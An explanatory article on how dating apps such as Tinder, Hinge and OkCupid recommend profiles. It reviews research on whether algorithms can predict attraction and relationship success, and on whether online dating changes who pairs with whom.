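# Harms and Incentives in Dating App Recommendation Algorithms

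## How do dating apps decide who sees whom?

Dating apps are phone applications on which people look for romantic or sexual partners. Each user posts a profile, mostly photographs with a few lines of text, and browses the profiles of others. A large city has far more profiles than anyone could view, so every app needs software, called a dating recommender, to choose which ones each user sees and in what order. Similar systems suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, but a dating recommendation succeeds only if both people accept it. Recommending people to each other in this way is called reciprocal recommendation.

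The business is large and fairly concentrated. The American company Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com, among others. Its *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reported 13.5 million paying users, 5% fewer than a year earlier, including 8.6 million on Tinder and 2.0 million on Hinge. FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reported that the number of paying users also fell in the third quarter. Most people on these apps pay nothing. Ventresca's *Hinge’s CEO insists the app doesn’t have an ‘attractiveness score’* (2024) reported that Hinge alone had more than 23 million users.

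The best-known estimate of how many couples meet online comes from a 2019 paper by Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen. *Imagining Algorithms to Believe In* (Narr, 2022) cites it for the figure that 40% of US couples were meeting online by 2017. That figure covers heterosexual couples who got together at about that time, and "online" includes social networks as well as dating services. The share among all existing couples is much lower, since many of them met before the apps existed. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, one in ten US adults with a partner had met that partner on a dating site or app, as had one in five partnered adults under 30.

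### From profile to date

Maya, an imaginary 29-year-old, has just installed a dating app. She adds photographs, gives her age and location, and sets whom she wants to meet. Tinder initially asks for little more than this. Hinge also lets free users set preferences for ethnicity and religion, but reserves the height and education settings for subscribers. These settings record stated preferences, or what people say they want in a partner. The app uses them mainly to remove people from Maya's pool before it ranks anyone.

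The recommender then ranks the remaining profiles, and this step gives it most of its influence. Maya may look at fifty profiles in an evening, so she is very unlikely to see a man ranked 3,000th. Ranking also determines Maya's exposure, which is how often and how prominently her own profile appears to other users.

Maya can like or pass on each profile. If she likes Tom and he has liked her too, they match and can start a conversation. On Tinder and Bumble, only users who have matched can write to each other. The recommender also uses every like and pass as evidence of Maya's revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests she wants. These can differ from her stated preferences. For example, she may ask for non-smokers but like smokers. Both can also differ from her reflective interests, meaning what she would endorse wanting after informed and unhurried thought, including in hindsight.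 Two years into a relationship, she may decide that neither her settings nor her swipes reflected what mattered to her.

After Maya and Tom match, the recommender has little left to do. They write to each other and perhaps meet. The company can count their messages, but it seldom learns whether a date took place and hardly ever what came of it. It therefore relies on proxies, measurable things such as likes and matches that stand in for the result people care about. Match Group now favours what it calls Sparks, a count of the users who get into a "six-way conversation", and treats them as its clearest sign of real connection. It also tracks retention, the share of users who stay active over a period, in its case 30 days. But Maya may leave because the app failed her, or because she and Tom are now a couple. Leaving because the app worked is called positive churn, and it lowers retention just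 as leaving because the app failed does.

### Questionnaires

Computer matchmaking is older than the web. In 1965, Harvard students started Operation Match, whose customers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and their ideal date, paid three dollars, and received by mail a list of names that a computer had picked. The psychologist Neil Clark Warren founded the website eHarmony in 2000. It used a much longer questionnaire and chose partners for its members instead of letting them search, on the theory that similarity in certain traits makes marriages last.

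OkCupid, a free dating site launched in 2004, let users write questions as well as answer them, and it soon had thousands. Narr describes how users answered each multiple-choice question, marked the answers they would accept from a date, and rated how much the question mattered. The site publicly explained how it turned these responses into a match percentage. To match Tom and Maya, it calculated the share of possible points that Tom's answers earned, based on which answers Maya accepted and how much each question mattered to her. It did the same for Maya's answers using Tom's preferences, then multiplied the two shares and took the square root. If Tom scores 90% on Maya's preferences and she scores 40% on his, their match percentage is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%, minus a margin for error if they have answered few questions in common.

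OkCupid's match percentage is already a reciprocal score that a patient user could check by hand. Its weakness is that it depends on stated preferences and on people's willingness to answer questions. It no longer sets the default order, but it is still available as an option, in reduced form on the phone app.

### Collaborative filtering and the reciprocal score

Swiping leaves little time for questionnaires, but it produces a record of every like and pass. The standard way to use this record is collaborative filtering, which online shops used long before dating apps did. Suppose Maya and Nina have liked many of the same men, and Nina has also liked Omar, whom Maya has not yet seen. The recommender moves Omar up Maya's list. The method's strength is that it needs no information about Omar except who liked him, but relying on likes also causes two familiar problems. New users have no record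 to work from (the "cold start" problem). Popular users have the most likes on record, so a carelessly designed system shows them to even more people (popularity bias).

A shop only has to predict what a customer will want, but a dating app deciding whether to show Omar to Maya also has to predict whether he is likely to want her. *RECON* (Pizzato, Rej and colleagues, 2010) was the first paper to treat this as a distinct kind of problem. Its system, also called RECON, uses the contents of profiles instead of overlapping likes. It counts how often each attribute appears among the people Maya has contacted. If eight of the ten men she wrote to were non-smokers and six of the ten were in their thirties, then a non-smoker of 34 fits her record well and a smoker of 45 fits it badly. RECON uses these counts to score how well Omar suits Maya's tastes. It then runs the same calculation from Omar's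 side, and the two scores can be very different.

That leaves the question of how to turn two numbers into one. Let Maya's predicted interest in Tom be 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and his in her 0.1. The ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is

(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.

RECON uses the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two numbers divided by their sum:

(2 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

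If a second pair are each moderately keen, at 0.5 and 0.5, their arithmetic and harmonic means are both 0.5. An app that ranks by the arithmetic mean therefore ranks them equally with Maya and Tom, although Tom will almost certainly pass on Maya. If the scores are treated as independent chances of a like, Maya and Tom match 9 times in 100 and the second pair 25 times. The harmonic mean correctly ranks the second pair higher because it can never exceed twice the smaller score, so one person's strong interest can't make up for the other's lack of it.

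The harmonic mean is one of several defensible choices. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) lists half a dozen alternatives from the research literature, including the geometric mean that OkCupid used, which gives 0.3 for Maya and Tom, and weighted averages in which one side counts for more. These formulas can rank pairs differently. Scores of 1.0 and 0.2 imply a better chance of a match than 0.4 and 0.4 (20% against 16%), yet the harmonic mean ranks the second pair higher. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how much to value balanced interest over the number of matches.

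Pizzato and colleagues tested RECON on data from a large Australian dating website. The data covered 90,000 users and 1.4 million messages over four weeks, according to *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012). Scoring both sides raised the success rate of the top ten recommendations from 26% to 45%, and for new users, who had almost no history, the rate was still 26%. Because the test used past records, it could show whether RECON picked out the exchanges that had gone well, but not what would have happened if people had received different suggestions, or whether they would have enjoyed meeting. But the gain is big enough to explain why nearly all later research systems score both sides. One of these, RCF, returned to collaborative filtering. *Photos Are All You Need for Reciprocal Recommendation in Online Dating* (2021) describes RCF as scoring Maya and Tom by how closely Maya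 resembles the other women who liked Tom, and how closely Tom resembles the men who liked Maya. RCF outperformed RECON on several measures.

### Tinder's desirability score

Tinder launched in 2012 with short profiles and a swipe, so it had little to match people on besides age, distance and photographs. One of its early solutions was to rate its users. SiliconANGLE's *Tinder plays cupid, only showing you people it thinks deserve your unattractiveness* (2016), following a report in *Fast Company*, described an internal rating, hidden from users, that staff called an "Elo score".

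The name comes from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating that rises by more when a player beats a stronger opponent. The chess formula first computes the result to be expected from the gap in ratings:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

The player's rating then changes by the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one, multiplied by a constant, often 32. A player rated 1400 has an expected result of 0.24 against one rated 1600, so a win adds 24 points. Beating someone rated 1200 adds only 8.

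Tinder never published its own version, but its executives' comments to *Fast Company* suggest that a like counted as a win. A user's score rose when a more desirable person returned a like, according to Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019), which quotes Jonathan Badeen, then a vice-president at Tinder, comparing the system to the video game Warcraft, where strong opponents are worth more points. The app then showed people to others with similar scores, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Tinder scraps desirability scores* (2019).

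This makes some engineering sense as a simple substitute for a reciprocal score, since two people who attract about the same amount of interest are more likely to like each other back than two who do not. But a single number ignores differences in taste, as if Maya and Nina wanted the same men in the same order. Researchers have since measured such desirability hierarchies on real dating sites, ranking users by how much interest they attract and from whom.

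In March 2019 Tinder announced that it had stopped using its Elo score, which it called "old news." Its help pages still carry the statement, along with an outline of the system that replaced the score. Tinder says the most important factor is using the app, and it gives priority to people who are active at the same time. Users have reason to welcome this because they don't want to write to abandoned profiles, and the company benefits too. Tinder also considers distance and the interests people list, and suggests profiles whose photographs resemble those a user has liked before. It adjusts what people see according to how often others like or pass on their profile and on all the profiles in their area.

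The last item, a record of how often people like or reject a profile, is just what a desirability score summarises. Mobile Marketing Magazine remarked at the time that the new system did not sound very different from the old. The statement rules out only one particular rating, and it comes close to confirming that the system uses popularity.

### Hinge and the stable marriage problem

Hinge uses a variation on a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The procedure pairs members of two groups, such as women and men, using each person's ranking of the other group. It is designed to produce stable pairings, meaning that no woman and man would both prefer each other to their assigned partners.

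The procedure runs in rounds. Each woman proposes to her first choice. Each man who has proposals provisionally keeps the one he likes best and refuses the rest. Every woman without a partner then proposes to the next man on her list, and a man can leave his provisional partner for a new proposer he prefers. The rounds stop when no one has a proposal left to make. Suppose Maya and Nina both put Tom first and Omar second, and Tom prefers Nina. Both propose to Tom, who keeps Nina and refuses Maya. Maya then proposes to Omar, who accepts. Maya would still rather have Tom, but Tom would not leave Nina for her, so no pair has a reason to break away. This holds for any number of people, because if a woman prefers some man to her partner, she has already proposed to him and he turned her down for someone he likes better. The procedure favours the side that proposes, which gets the best partners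 that any stable arrangement allows.

Cities use related methods to assign school places, and hospitals use them to assign trainee doctors. The method is useful to a dating app because it limits crowding. A plain ranking could put Tom at the top of a thousand women's lists, but one-to-one pairing can pair him with only one of them at a time.

Hinge users, however, do not rank every other user. A spokesperson told Ventresca that the company combines the procedure with machine learning, which predicts users' preferences from their past likes. Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder and then its chief executive, described a "taste profile" that gives equal weight to the people a user likes and the people who like that user back. He added that "we don't really have an attractiveness score". Hinge has not said which side proposes, how often the procedure runs, or how a method that assigns each person one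 partner can fill a feed with many profiles. It also has not explained how the procedure works for gay and lesbian users. Gale and Shapley showed that a stable arrangement may not exist when everyone belongs to a single group.

Hinge's Standouts feed openly departs from even-handed scoring. It shows the profiles that are getting the most attention, and a user can approach them only by sending a Rose, a stronger form of like that is free once a week and otherwise costs money. McLeod said the feed leans towards people the user will probably like, and less towards people who will like the user back. A pair like Maya and Tom, at 0.9 and 0.1, can therefore appear there. To run the feed, Hinge must also keep some measure of who attracts the most interest.

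### The AI features of 2025 and 2026

The newest methods bring back the questionnaire in another form. In Chemistry, a Tinder feature, users answer a set of questions and may also let the app look through the photos on their phone. According to Tinder, the phone scans the camera roll and selects pictures that seem informative. Those pictures go temporarily to Tinder's servers and to an outside AI provider, whose software turns them into "Photo Insights", short descriptions of the user's interests, personality or lifestyle. The user chooses which descriptions to keep, and Tinder deletes the others within 90 days.

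The app uses these descriptions, the answers, and the user's profile and activity to select a small number of suggestions, which Tinder's *Chemistry* calls Drops. It can also tell the user why a given person might suit them. The stated aim is to find profiles with "a high chance of sparking a conversation", so conversation is the proxy. Users can inspect and delete the insights about themselves, or ignore the feature. Tinder's *AI-powered matching* describes much the same tool under a different name, with a "Daily Drop".

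Tinder does not identify the model it uses, but describing people from their photos is a task for the kind of system that powers chatbots. The descriptions let a recommender use facts that profiles have no field for, and give it information about new users before they have liked anybody. However, photos can reveal more than users might volunteer. Tinder warns that the descriptions may be wrong and may touch on religion, politics or culture. The mention of religion is in tension with an older assurance on its help pages that the algorithm does not track religion or ethnicity, although users can review each description before the app uses it.

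Chemistry is still an addition to Tinder's ordinary deck of profiles, but the deck has also changed. According to Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Status update summary* (2026), the company told investors in March 2026 that it had rebuilt Tinder's matching algorithm with AI, added a Learning Mode that responds to feedback in real time, and extended Chemistry to the United States and Canada.

Other companies use AI at different stages between profile and date. *Hinge-chefen* (Christiansson, 2026) reports that Jackie Jantos, who now runs Hinge, told the BBC that its AI should help young users express themselves without writing for them. Such tools change profiles and messages, but the recommender still chooses who sees whom. A new app called Known instead uses AI to pick the match. At an event described in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), guests received an envelope naming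 the person the AI had picked for them, much as Operation Match's customers had sixty years before.

### What companies have disclosed and what users infer

Tinder and Hinge have named many of the factors their recommenders use, but neither has published the weights it gives to activity, distance or past likes, or the exact result its system tries to maximise. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that reviews the privacy of consumer products, complained that Tinder's 2019 post raised more questions than it answered. The companies' disclosures come from interviews, help pages and investor presentations, and outsiders cannot audit them.

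Users form their own theories about how the apps choose whom to show them. Narr interviewed 48 people, most of them working in New York, in 2017 and 2018, and read a decade of posts on Reddit's OkCupid and Tinder forums. Only a few interviewees knew how the systems worked. Many Tinder users believe that the app makes good dates hard to find so that people will pay for extra features. On TikTok, Hinge users complain of "Rose Jail", meaning that the app holds the most attractive people back in Standouts. McLeod denies that Hinge steers anyone towards paying.

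Users cannot tell from their own experience why an app shows them some people and not others. Suppose Maya stops seeing the men she finds most attractive. The app may be hiding them to sell Roses. It may also, without any such motive, be ranking profiles by a reciprocal score. If those men rarely like profiles such as hers, a score of 0.9 for her interest and 0.1 for theirs would combine to 0.18, which would put them at the bottom of her deck. Or there may be few such men within ten miles. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the company's own records or an experiment in which someone other than the company controls who sees whom.

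## Can an algorithm predict which two people will suit each other?

A dating app could use a reciprocal score to predict any of three events: Maya and Tom like each other's profiles, they are attracted to each other when they meet, or they form a relationship that lasts. An app can be good at predicting the first and no better than guesswork at the third, so saying that a matching algorithm "works" means little without saying which event it predicts.

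### Likes

Recommenders predict likes and replies fairly well, as RECON's test on past messages showed. OkCupid's match percentage also correlated with the success of messages, the length of conversations and whether people swapped contact details, according to *We Experiment On Human Beings!* by the site's co-founder Christian Rudder (2014). But these results don't show how well an app predicts Maya's own taste, because an app can also raise its success rate by showing everyone the people most users like, or those who answer almost anybody.

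Likes may be easy to predict because people base them on so little. OkCupid once hid the text of some profiles half the time and compared the ratings each profile received with and without it. Rudder estimated that the text made up less than 10% of what people thought of a profile. The site had earlier asked users to rate each other separately for looks and personality. After 25 votes, the two scores were within half a point of each other for 92% of the people in his sample.

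Looks seem to matter less in person than on a profile. OkCupid also ran an app that set up blind dates, and Rudder found that women who used it enjoyed their dates about equally whatever the man looked like. He described the men's results as very similar. When the same women browsed profiles on the main site, they judged by looks as much as everyone else did. Enjoying a date doesn't necessarily mean wanting a second one, and people who agree to blind dates are unusual. But their unusual taste can't explain the difference, because the comparison is between the same people in two settings.

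### Attraction on meeting

Speed dating provides the most direct test of whether anyone can predict attraction. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) used data from 163 students who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 187 who attended in 2007, all looking for partners of the opposite sex. Each student first filled in a half-hour questionnaire with more than a hundred measures, including personality, values, self-rated attractiveness and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, they had about twelve four-minute dates, and after each one they rated their desire for the other person on a scale from 1 to 9.

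Any such rating mixes several things. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. Maya is choosy and gives her dates an average of 4, which is 1 below the overall average. Tom is popular and receives an average of 6.5, which is 1.5 above it. From these facts alone, Maya should give Tom 5 − 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. If she gives him an 8, the remaining 2.5 points are attraction specific to the pair:

8 − 5 − (−1) − 1.5 = 2.5.

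People hope a matchmaker can predict this remainder. Anyone can see that Tom is popular, but predicting the extra 2.5 points would mean predicting something specific to Maya and Tom as a pair.

Joel and colleagues split the variance, a measure of how much the ratings differ from one another, into these components. They then tried to predict each component from the questionnaires with random forests. This method builds thousands of decision trees from random selections of people and questions, averages their predictions, and checks them against people it left out. It can find combinations that nobody specified in advance, such as a trait that appeals only to people with low self-esteem. The researchers also tested whether models built on the 2005 students could predict the 2007 students' ratings.

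| Part of the rating | Share of all variance | Share of that part the questionnaires explained | Correlation between prediction and result in the 2007 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| How choosy a person is | 12–14% | 5–18% | 0.19 |
| How desired a person is | 23–26% | 18–27% | 0.26 |
| Attraction specific to the pair | 31–36% | −5% to 1% | −0.06 for men, 0.02 for women |

Measurement error accounts for the rest of the variance. The negative percentages mean that the model did worse than guessing the average for every pair. So the questionnaires could not predict at all the largest part of attraction, which is the part that matching companies sell.

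The method does not fully explain the failure. When the researchers gave it the students' impressions from just after each date, such as whether they had felt chemistry, it explained 16–29% of the pair-specific attraction. It also found combinations of traits and preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. Pair-specific attraction was real and measurable, but only after the two people had met.

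This result has limits, however. The students were close in age and had much in common. In a more varied group, an algorithm would predict somewhat better just by not pairing 20-year-olds with 40-year-olds. Attraction might also depend on many combinations of traits whose effects are so small that only a sample of many thousands would reveal them. And the researchers had no photographs or records of past likes. Collaborative filtering might pick up Maya's liking for a certain kind of face, which no questionnaire records. The study is therefore strongest as evidence against matching by questionnaire, the method of eHarmony, the original OkCupid and, in part, Tinder's Chemistry.

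### Stated ideals

A simpler form of matching pairs people with partners who have the traits they say they want. If Maya says she wants someone funny and ambitious, the app finds her funny, ambitious men. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) examined how much such matching matters by surveying 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, then rated a real person on the same traits and said how they felt about that person romantically. People in relationships rated their partner, and single people rated the person they most wanted to be with.

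The match between Maya's ideals and her description of Tom is hard to measure because nearly everyone wants a kind partner, and people who are fond of someone tend to call that person kind. Her ideals and her description would therefore agree even if her ideals had no influence on her feelings. Eastwick and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average rating for each trait, so the match reflected whether Tom was unusual in the ways Maya's ideals were unusual.

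After this correction, a rise of one standard deviation in the match went with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in romantic feeling, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance. The effect fell to 0.11 once the researchers also accounted for how well the partner fitted what people in general want. For single traits, the effect was even smaller. Someone who asks for a funny partner should care more about humour than someone who doesn't, but across the 35 traits the average effect of this kind was 0.04.

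These effects are small but probably not zero, and they appeared among single people as well as couples. They were about the same size in a separate American sample, where some people had stated their ideals while single and entered a relationship within the next few months. A dating app would have a harder task because it has to work from what strangers write about themselves. The participants were rating someone they already knew and had chosen, and their hopes could have influenced the ratings.

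People also misjudged what mattered to them. Both sexes, and women especially, rated attractiveness as less important than it turned out to be. Women overestimated how much a partner's earning potential mattered, and men underestimated it. An app that used these answers as strict filters would remove people its users would have liked.

### Lasting relationships

Research on lasting relationships nearly always begins with people who are already together. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) has the largest collection of such data, pooling 43 datasets on 11,196 couples. The studies followed couples for 14 months on average. The researchers again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied each person was with the relationship at the start and end of each study.

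The best predictors by far were people's own judgements of the relationship, such as how committed their partner seemed, how much they appreciated their partner, and how often they fought. These explained 45% of the variance in satisfaction at the start and up to 18% at the end. Even the 45% overstates how well the method predicts satisfaction, because feeling lucky to have a partner and reporting being satisfied are largely the same judgement. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general factor captured most of the variance across 34 common relationship measures.

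No app can ask Maya how much she appreciates a man she has never met. It can ask only about her and about him, and those traits predict satisfaction much less well. A person's own traits explained 19% of their satisfaction at the start, their partner's traits explained 5%, and the two sets together explained 21%. Random forests would have detected traits that worked well in combination, so good and bad pairings can account for little of that 21%. The useful traits included general satisfaction with life and freedom from depression. An app that relied on them would learn which of its customers tend to be content, but not whom they should be with.

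No set of measures explained more than 5% of the change in satisfaction over time. So even with full questionnaires from both partners, the researchers could hardly tell which couples would grow happier or unhappier.

Studies of couples leave out pairs who bored or annoyed each other on the first date and never got together. This omission favours the sceptics, because compatibility may well matter more among strangers than among established couples. To find out, researchers would have to question people before they met and then follow the ones who got together. When Joel and colleagues published the speed-dating study, they knew of nobody who had done this.

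### What the companies claimed

Matching companies have claimed much more than this evidence supports. Joel and colleagues noted that Chemistry.com and OkCupid offered customers people they would click with on first meeting, while eHarmony claimed to predict long-term compatibility. The best-known critique is a 2012 review by Eli Finkel, Paul Eastwick and three other psychologists. They argued that customers pay for matches chosen uniquely for them, and that the strongest predictors of how a relationship goes, such as closeness and commitment, do not exist until two people have met. An algorithm that works from profiles cannot use these predictors.

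Finkel and Eastwick also worked on the speed-dating study, and Eastwick worked on both of the large international projects, so much of the evidence against matching comes from a small group of researchers. This overlap is less worrying for the later projects, which drew on dozens of laboratories and registered their analyses in advance.

The companies can fairly reply that an algorithm might be useful without predicting attraction. It could show Maya people who would suit her in the long run and leave her to find out which of them she is attracted to. The researchers accept that this is possible, but showing it would require the missing before-and-after study. OkCupid defended its match percentage by saying that, by internal measures, it was "very good at predicting relationships". The measures Rudder named were messages, conversations and exchanges of contact details, all of which come before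 a relationship.

Rudder worried that the score might work only because users could see it. OkCupid tested this by telling some pairs with a true match of 30% that they were a 90% match. In *OKCupid*, Malysz (2016) reports that pairs who saw the true figure had a 14.2% chance of a first message being sent, and about 10% of those messages led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as four or more messages. For pairs who saw the false 90%, the figures were 16.9% and 17%. Multiplying the two figures for each group implies that the false score roughly doubled the chance of a conversation, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

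OkCupid then ran the test more broadly. According to *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014), it took pairs with true match scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair one of those three scores at random, so two-thirds of the scores shown were wrong. Pairs were most likely to have a conversation when they were a good match and were told so. But poor matches shown a high score were about as likely to have one as good matches shown a low score. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards.

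Because the company chose who saw which score, the experiment is good evidence that a displayed score changes behaviour. Rudder concluded that suggestion also makes people like each other, but an exchange of four messages can't show that. As one reader pointed out under his post, people who trust the site will persevere with a dull conversation because of the score. The post also left out the sample sizes.

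However, the experiment weakens one common kind of evidence. If users can see a compatibility score, a correlation between the score and their conversations proves very little, because the score may be causing the conversations. The same doubt applies to the reasons Tinder's Chemistry gives for its suggestions, since a plausible reason might start a conversation whether or not it was true. To test its algorithm, a company would have to hide the score.

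### Simulated dates

Recent attempts use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to simulate the meeting that a questionnaire cannot capture. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) used records of 8,378 four-minute speed dates among 552 people between 2002 and 2004. One model turned each person's questionnaire into a short character sketch. A second model simulated a date between the two characters, and an "observer" model rated the couple's compatibility from the transcript.

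The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair who matched above a randomly chosen pair who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. With only the information available before the date, the simulation scored 0.60 and logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method, scored 0.61. Both could reach that level just by predicting who was popular or easy to please, so the result doesn't show that the simulation detected anything specific to a pair.

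Shang and colleagues also proved that the pairings converge on the best stable ones as the simulated people come to behave like the real ones. The theorem assumes that a few critical moments decide how relationships turn out and that people respond to them consistently. More importantly, it assumes that a questionnaire can produce an accurate simulation of a person, which is the hard part.

A second project, *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), did better on a different problem: predicting whether existing couples would still be together two years later. It simulated each couple at turning points such as a relocation or a serious quarrel. The simulation was right for 65 of 101 couples (64.4%), while predictions from character sketches alone were right for 49 (48.5%), no better than chance. The gain is promising but uncertain, with an estimated range of 2 to 29 percentage points. The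 researchers also compared their result with a coin toss, but not with the obvious alternative of always guessing the more common outcome.

The sketches drew on what partners had reported about each other, including how they behaved in conflicts. In *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023) found signs of later break-up in how couples' emotions changed during a pleasant conversation. Both studies used information from people who were already together. Yue and colleagues say their system is not a matchmaking algorithm, though they hope to build one that would test a simulated version of a user with a pool of possible partners.

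So far, language models have not improved predictions of which strangers will suit each other. Both simulations used fairly small models, and stronger ones would surely imitate people more convincingly. But they would still rely on questionnaire answers, which did not predict pair-specific attraction in the speed-dating study. Richer material, such as recordings of first conversations, seems more likely to help than a stronger model.

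### Why apps settle for likes

A dating app may record dozens of a user's likes and passes in an evening, but it rarely records any sign of how a match turned out. Engineers train the recommender on the results they can record and keep the changes that improve those results. The software can therefore end up optimising likes even if nobody at the company prefers them to relationships, because the company can predict likes but not relationships.

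OkCupid's blind dates suggest that people pass on profiles of people whose company they would enjoy, so a recommender that predicts likes can keep apart people who would get on. Suppose Maya would get on with Omar, but he photographs badly. The recommender correctly predicts that she won't like his profile and ranks him low, so they never meet, and the prediction counts as a success in the company's data.

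## Do dating apps change whom people end up with?

If a recommender can keep Maya and Omar apart, recommenders with millions of users might change which kinds of couples form. Social scientists study this mainly by looking at sorting, the tendency of people to pair up with others of similar age, education, race or religion. Apps could affect sorting in three ways. They offer a larger and more varied pool of people than most users would otherwise meet. Their interfaces encourage quick judgements from a photograph and a few facts. Their recommenders determine which part of the pool each user sees.

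These causes are hard to tell apart from their results. Suppose Maya has a degree, as do 80% of the single men she meets through friends and work, and she is twice as likely to choose any given graduate as any given non-graduate. The chance that her partner has a degree is then

(0.8 × 2) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 89%.

On the app, only 40% of the men have degrees. With the same preference, her chance of ending up with a graduate falls to 57%, purely because the pool is different. If the app shows each man's education next to his photo, and this makes her 4.5 times as likely to choose a given graduate as a given non-graduate, the chance rises to 75%. It would also rise to 75% if she kept her original preference but graduates made up 60% of the men the recommender showed her. A survey of couples would give the same result in both cases.

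### A site where users searched for themselves

One way to separate the causes is to study a site that had no recommender. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) used 2003 data from such a site. Its users, in Boston and San Diego, entered an age range and a location, browsed the results and emailed whomever they liked.

The researchers had data on which profiles 5,787 men and women viewed and whom they then contacted. They used these choices to estimate how much users valued looks, income, education and other traits in a partner. They ran the Gale–Shapley procedure on these preferences to simulate couples, then compared them with the real matches, meaning pairs who had swapped contact details or written something like "let's meet". They also reweighted the users to resemble the two cities' wider populations, simulated marriages among them, and compared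 these with married couples in the census.

The table shows the correlation between partners on each trait, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect correlation. The figures for married couples' looks come from older, smaller studies.

| Trait | Real matches on the site | Simulated matches | Married couples | Simulated marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
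| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.18 |

Users' preferences alone reproduced much of the sorting on the site, so similar people pair up even when they can easily contact anyone and no software steers them. By users' own estimated preferences, their matches were also about as good as those the Gale–Shapley procedure would have given them. A recommender based only on the preferences shown in their emails would have done little to improve those matches.

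Education among married couples is the big exception. Hitsch and colleagues suggest that search frictions, the practical limits on whom people can meet, may explain part of the gap. Many couples meet at college or work, among people with similar schooling. In a national survey of American women from about the same time, the correlation in education was 0.56 for dating couples and 0.54 for married ones, which is evidence against the explanation that people are stricter about whom they marry than whom they date.

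The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, because the simulation includes a large random element for tastes the researchers couldn't observe. Without that element, the predicted correlation between partners' education rises from 0.19 to 0.53, close to the real figure.

### Couples who met online

If people end up with similar partners partly because of limits on whom they can meet, then couples who met online should be more mixed than those who met offline. Thomas (2019) tested this in *Online Exogamy Reconsidered*, using a national survey that asked Americans in 2009 and 2017 how they had met their partners. The analysis covered 3,036 couples who had met since 1996 and adjusted for many differences between them, including the diversity of the places where they lived.

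Couples who had met online were 6 percentage points more likely than other couples to be interracial and 7.5 points more likely to consist of one graduate and one non-graduate. They were also 12.5 points more likely to differ in religion, though that figure comes only from the 2009 survey. The odds of a difference were more than 1.5 times as high for race and education and 1.8 times as high for religion. But the age gap between partners was about seven months smaller, and they were no more or less likely to support different political parties.

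"Online" here covers more than dating services. The increase in interracial couples was clearest among those who had met elsewhere on the internet, such as in games and chat rooms, and was only borderline for dating sites and apps. The age effect appeared only among couples from dating sites and apps, who were almost a year closer in age than couples who had met offline. The interface probably explains this, because most dating sites make age a main search setting and games do not.

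Even if meeting online caused all these differences, it would have changed the population only modestly. About 31% of couples formed in the 2010s had met online, and 31% of 6 points is just under 2 points. Thomas estimated that without the internet the interracial share of new couples would have been about 1.8 points lower, a difference within the survey's margin of error.

The main reason for doubt is selection. People who are open to a partner of another race or religion may also be more inclined to look online, and they might have found such a partner anyway. If the results came from unusual early adopters, they should have faded as online dating became common. Thomas found no clear sign of such fading, but could not rule out other unmeasured differences between people who meet online and those who meet offline.

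Thomas also used the survey to test the ranking indirectly. In a small town Maya can look through every profile herself, but in a large city she depends on the software to choose which ones she sees. If recommenders strongly affected sorting, the effect should therefore vary with city size, and Thomas found no such variation. This is weak evidence about today's apps, because only 42 couples in the sample said they had met through one.

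*The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026) uses newer data and compares platforms. It tracks how often people in each US state searched the web for eleven dating services between 2008 and 2018, and whether marriage patterns changed as each service became more popular. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for Tinder went with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of marriages between people of the same race. That share fell by 3 points in total over the period. The same rise in searches went with a fall of 0.4 points for eHarmony, but an increase of 0.5 points for Match.com and Zoosk.

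The study found almost no link between a dating service's popularity and marriages between people of equal education. The exception was Coffee Meets Bagel, a small service whose popularity was associated with slightly fewer such marriages. This result deserves little weight, because the study tested eleven services against two outcomes, and about one of those 22 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

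Searches measure public interest in a service, not how many people use it. The Tinder result could also be due to either its pool of users or its interface, since Tinder had the most users and, unlike most of its rivals, no race filter. But Hwang and colleagues also surveyed people about their past relationships and compared the partners each person had met online and offline. In densely populated areas, partners met online were less often of the same race, except among people who strongly preferred their own. This comparison controls for traits that don't change over a person's life, so it accounts for selection better than comparing different people does.

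Results from other countries do not all agree. According to a summary in *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada*, couples who met online were more mixed in education in Australia, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, but less mixed in South Korea. The Korean data came from a single matchmaking platform, where couples were more mixed in occupation. Sorting by income has had less attention, and neither Thomas nor Hwang and colleagues compared partners' incomes.

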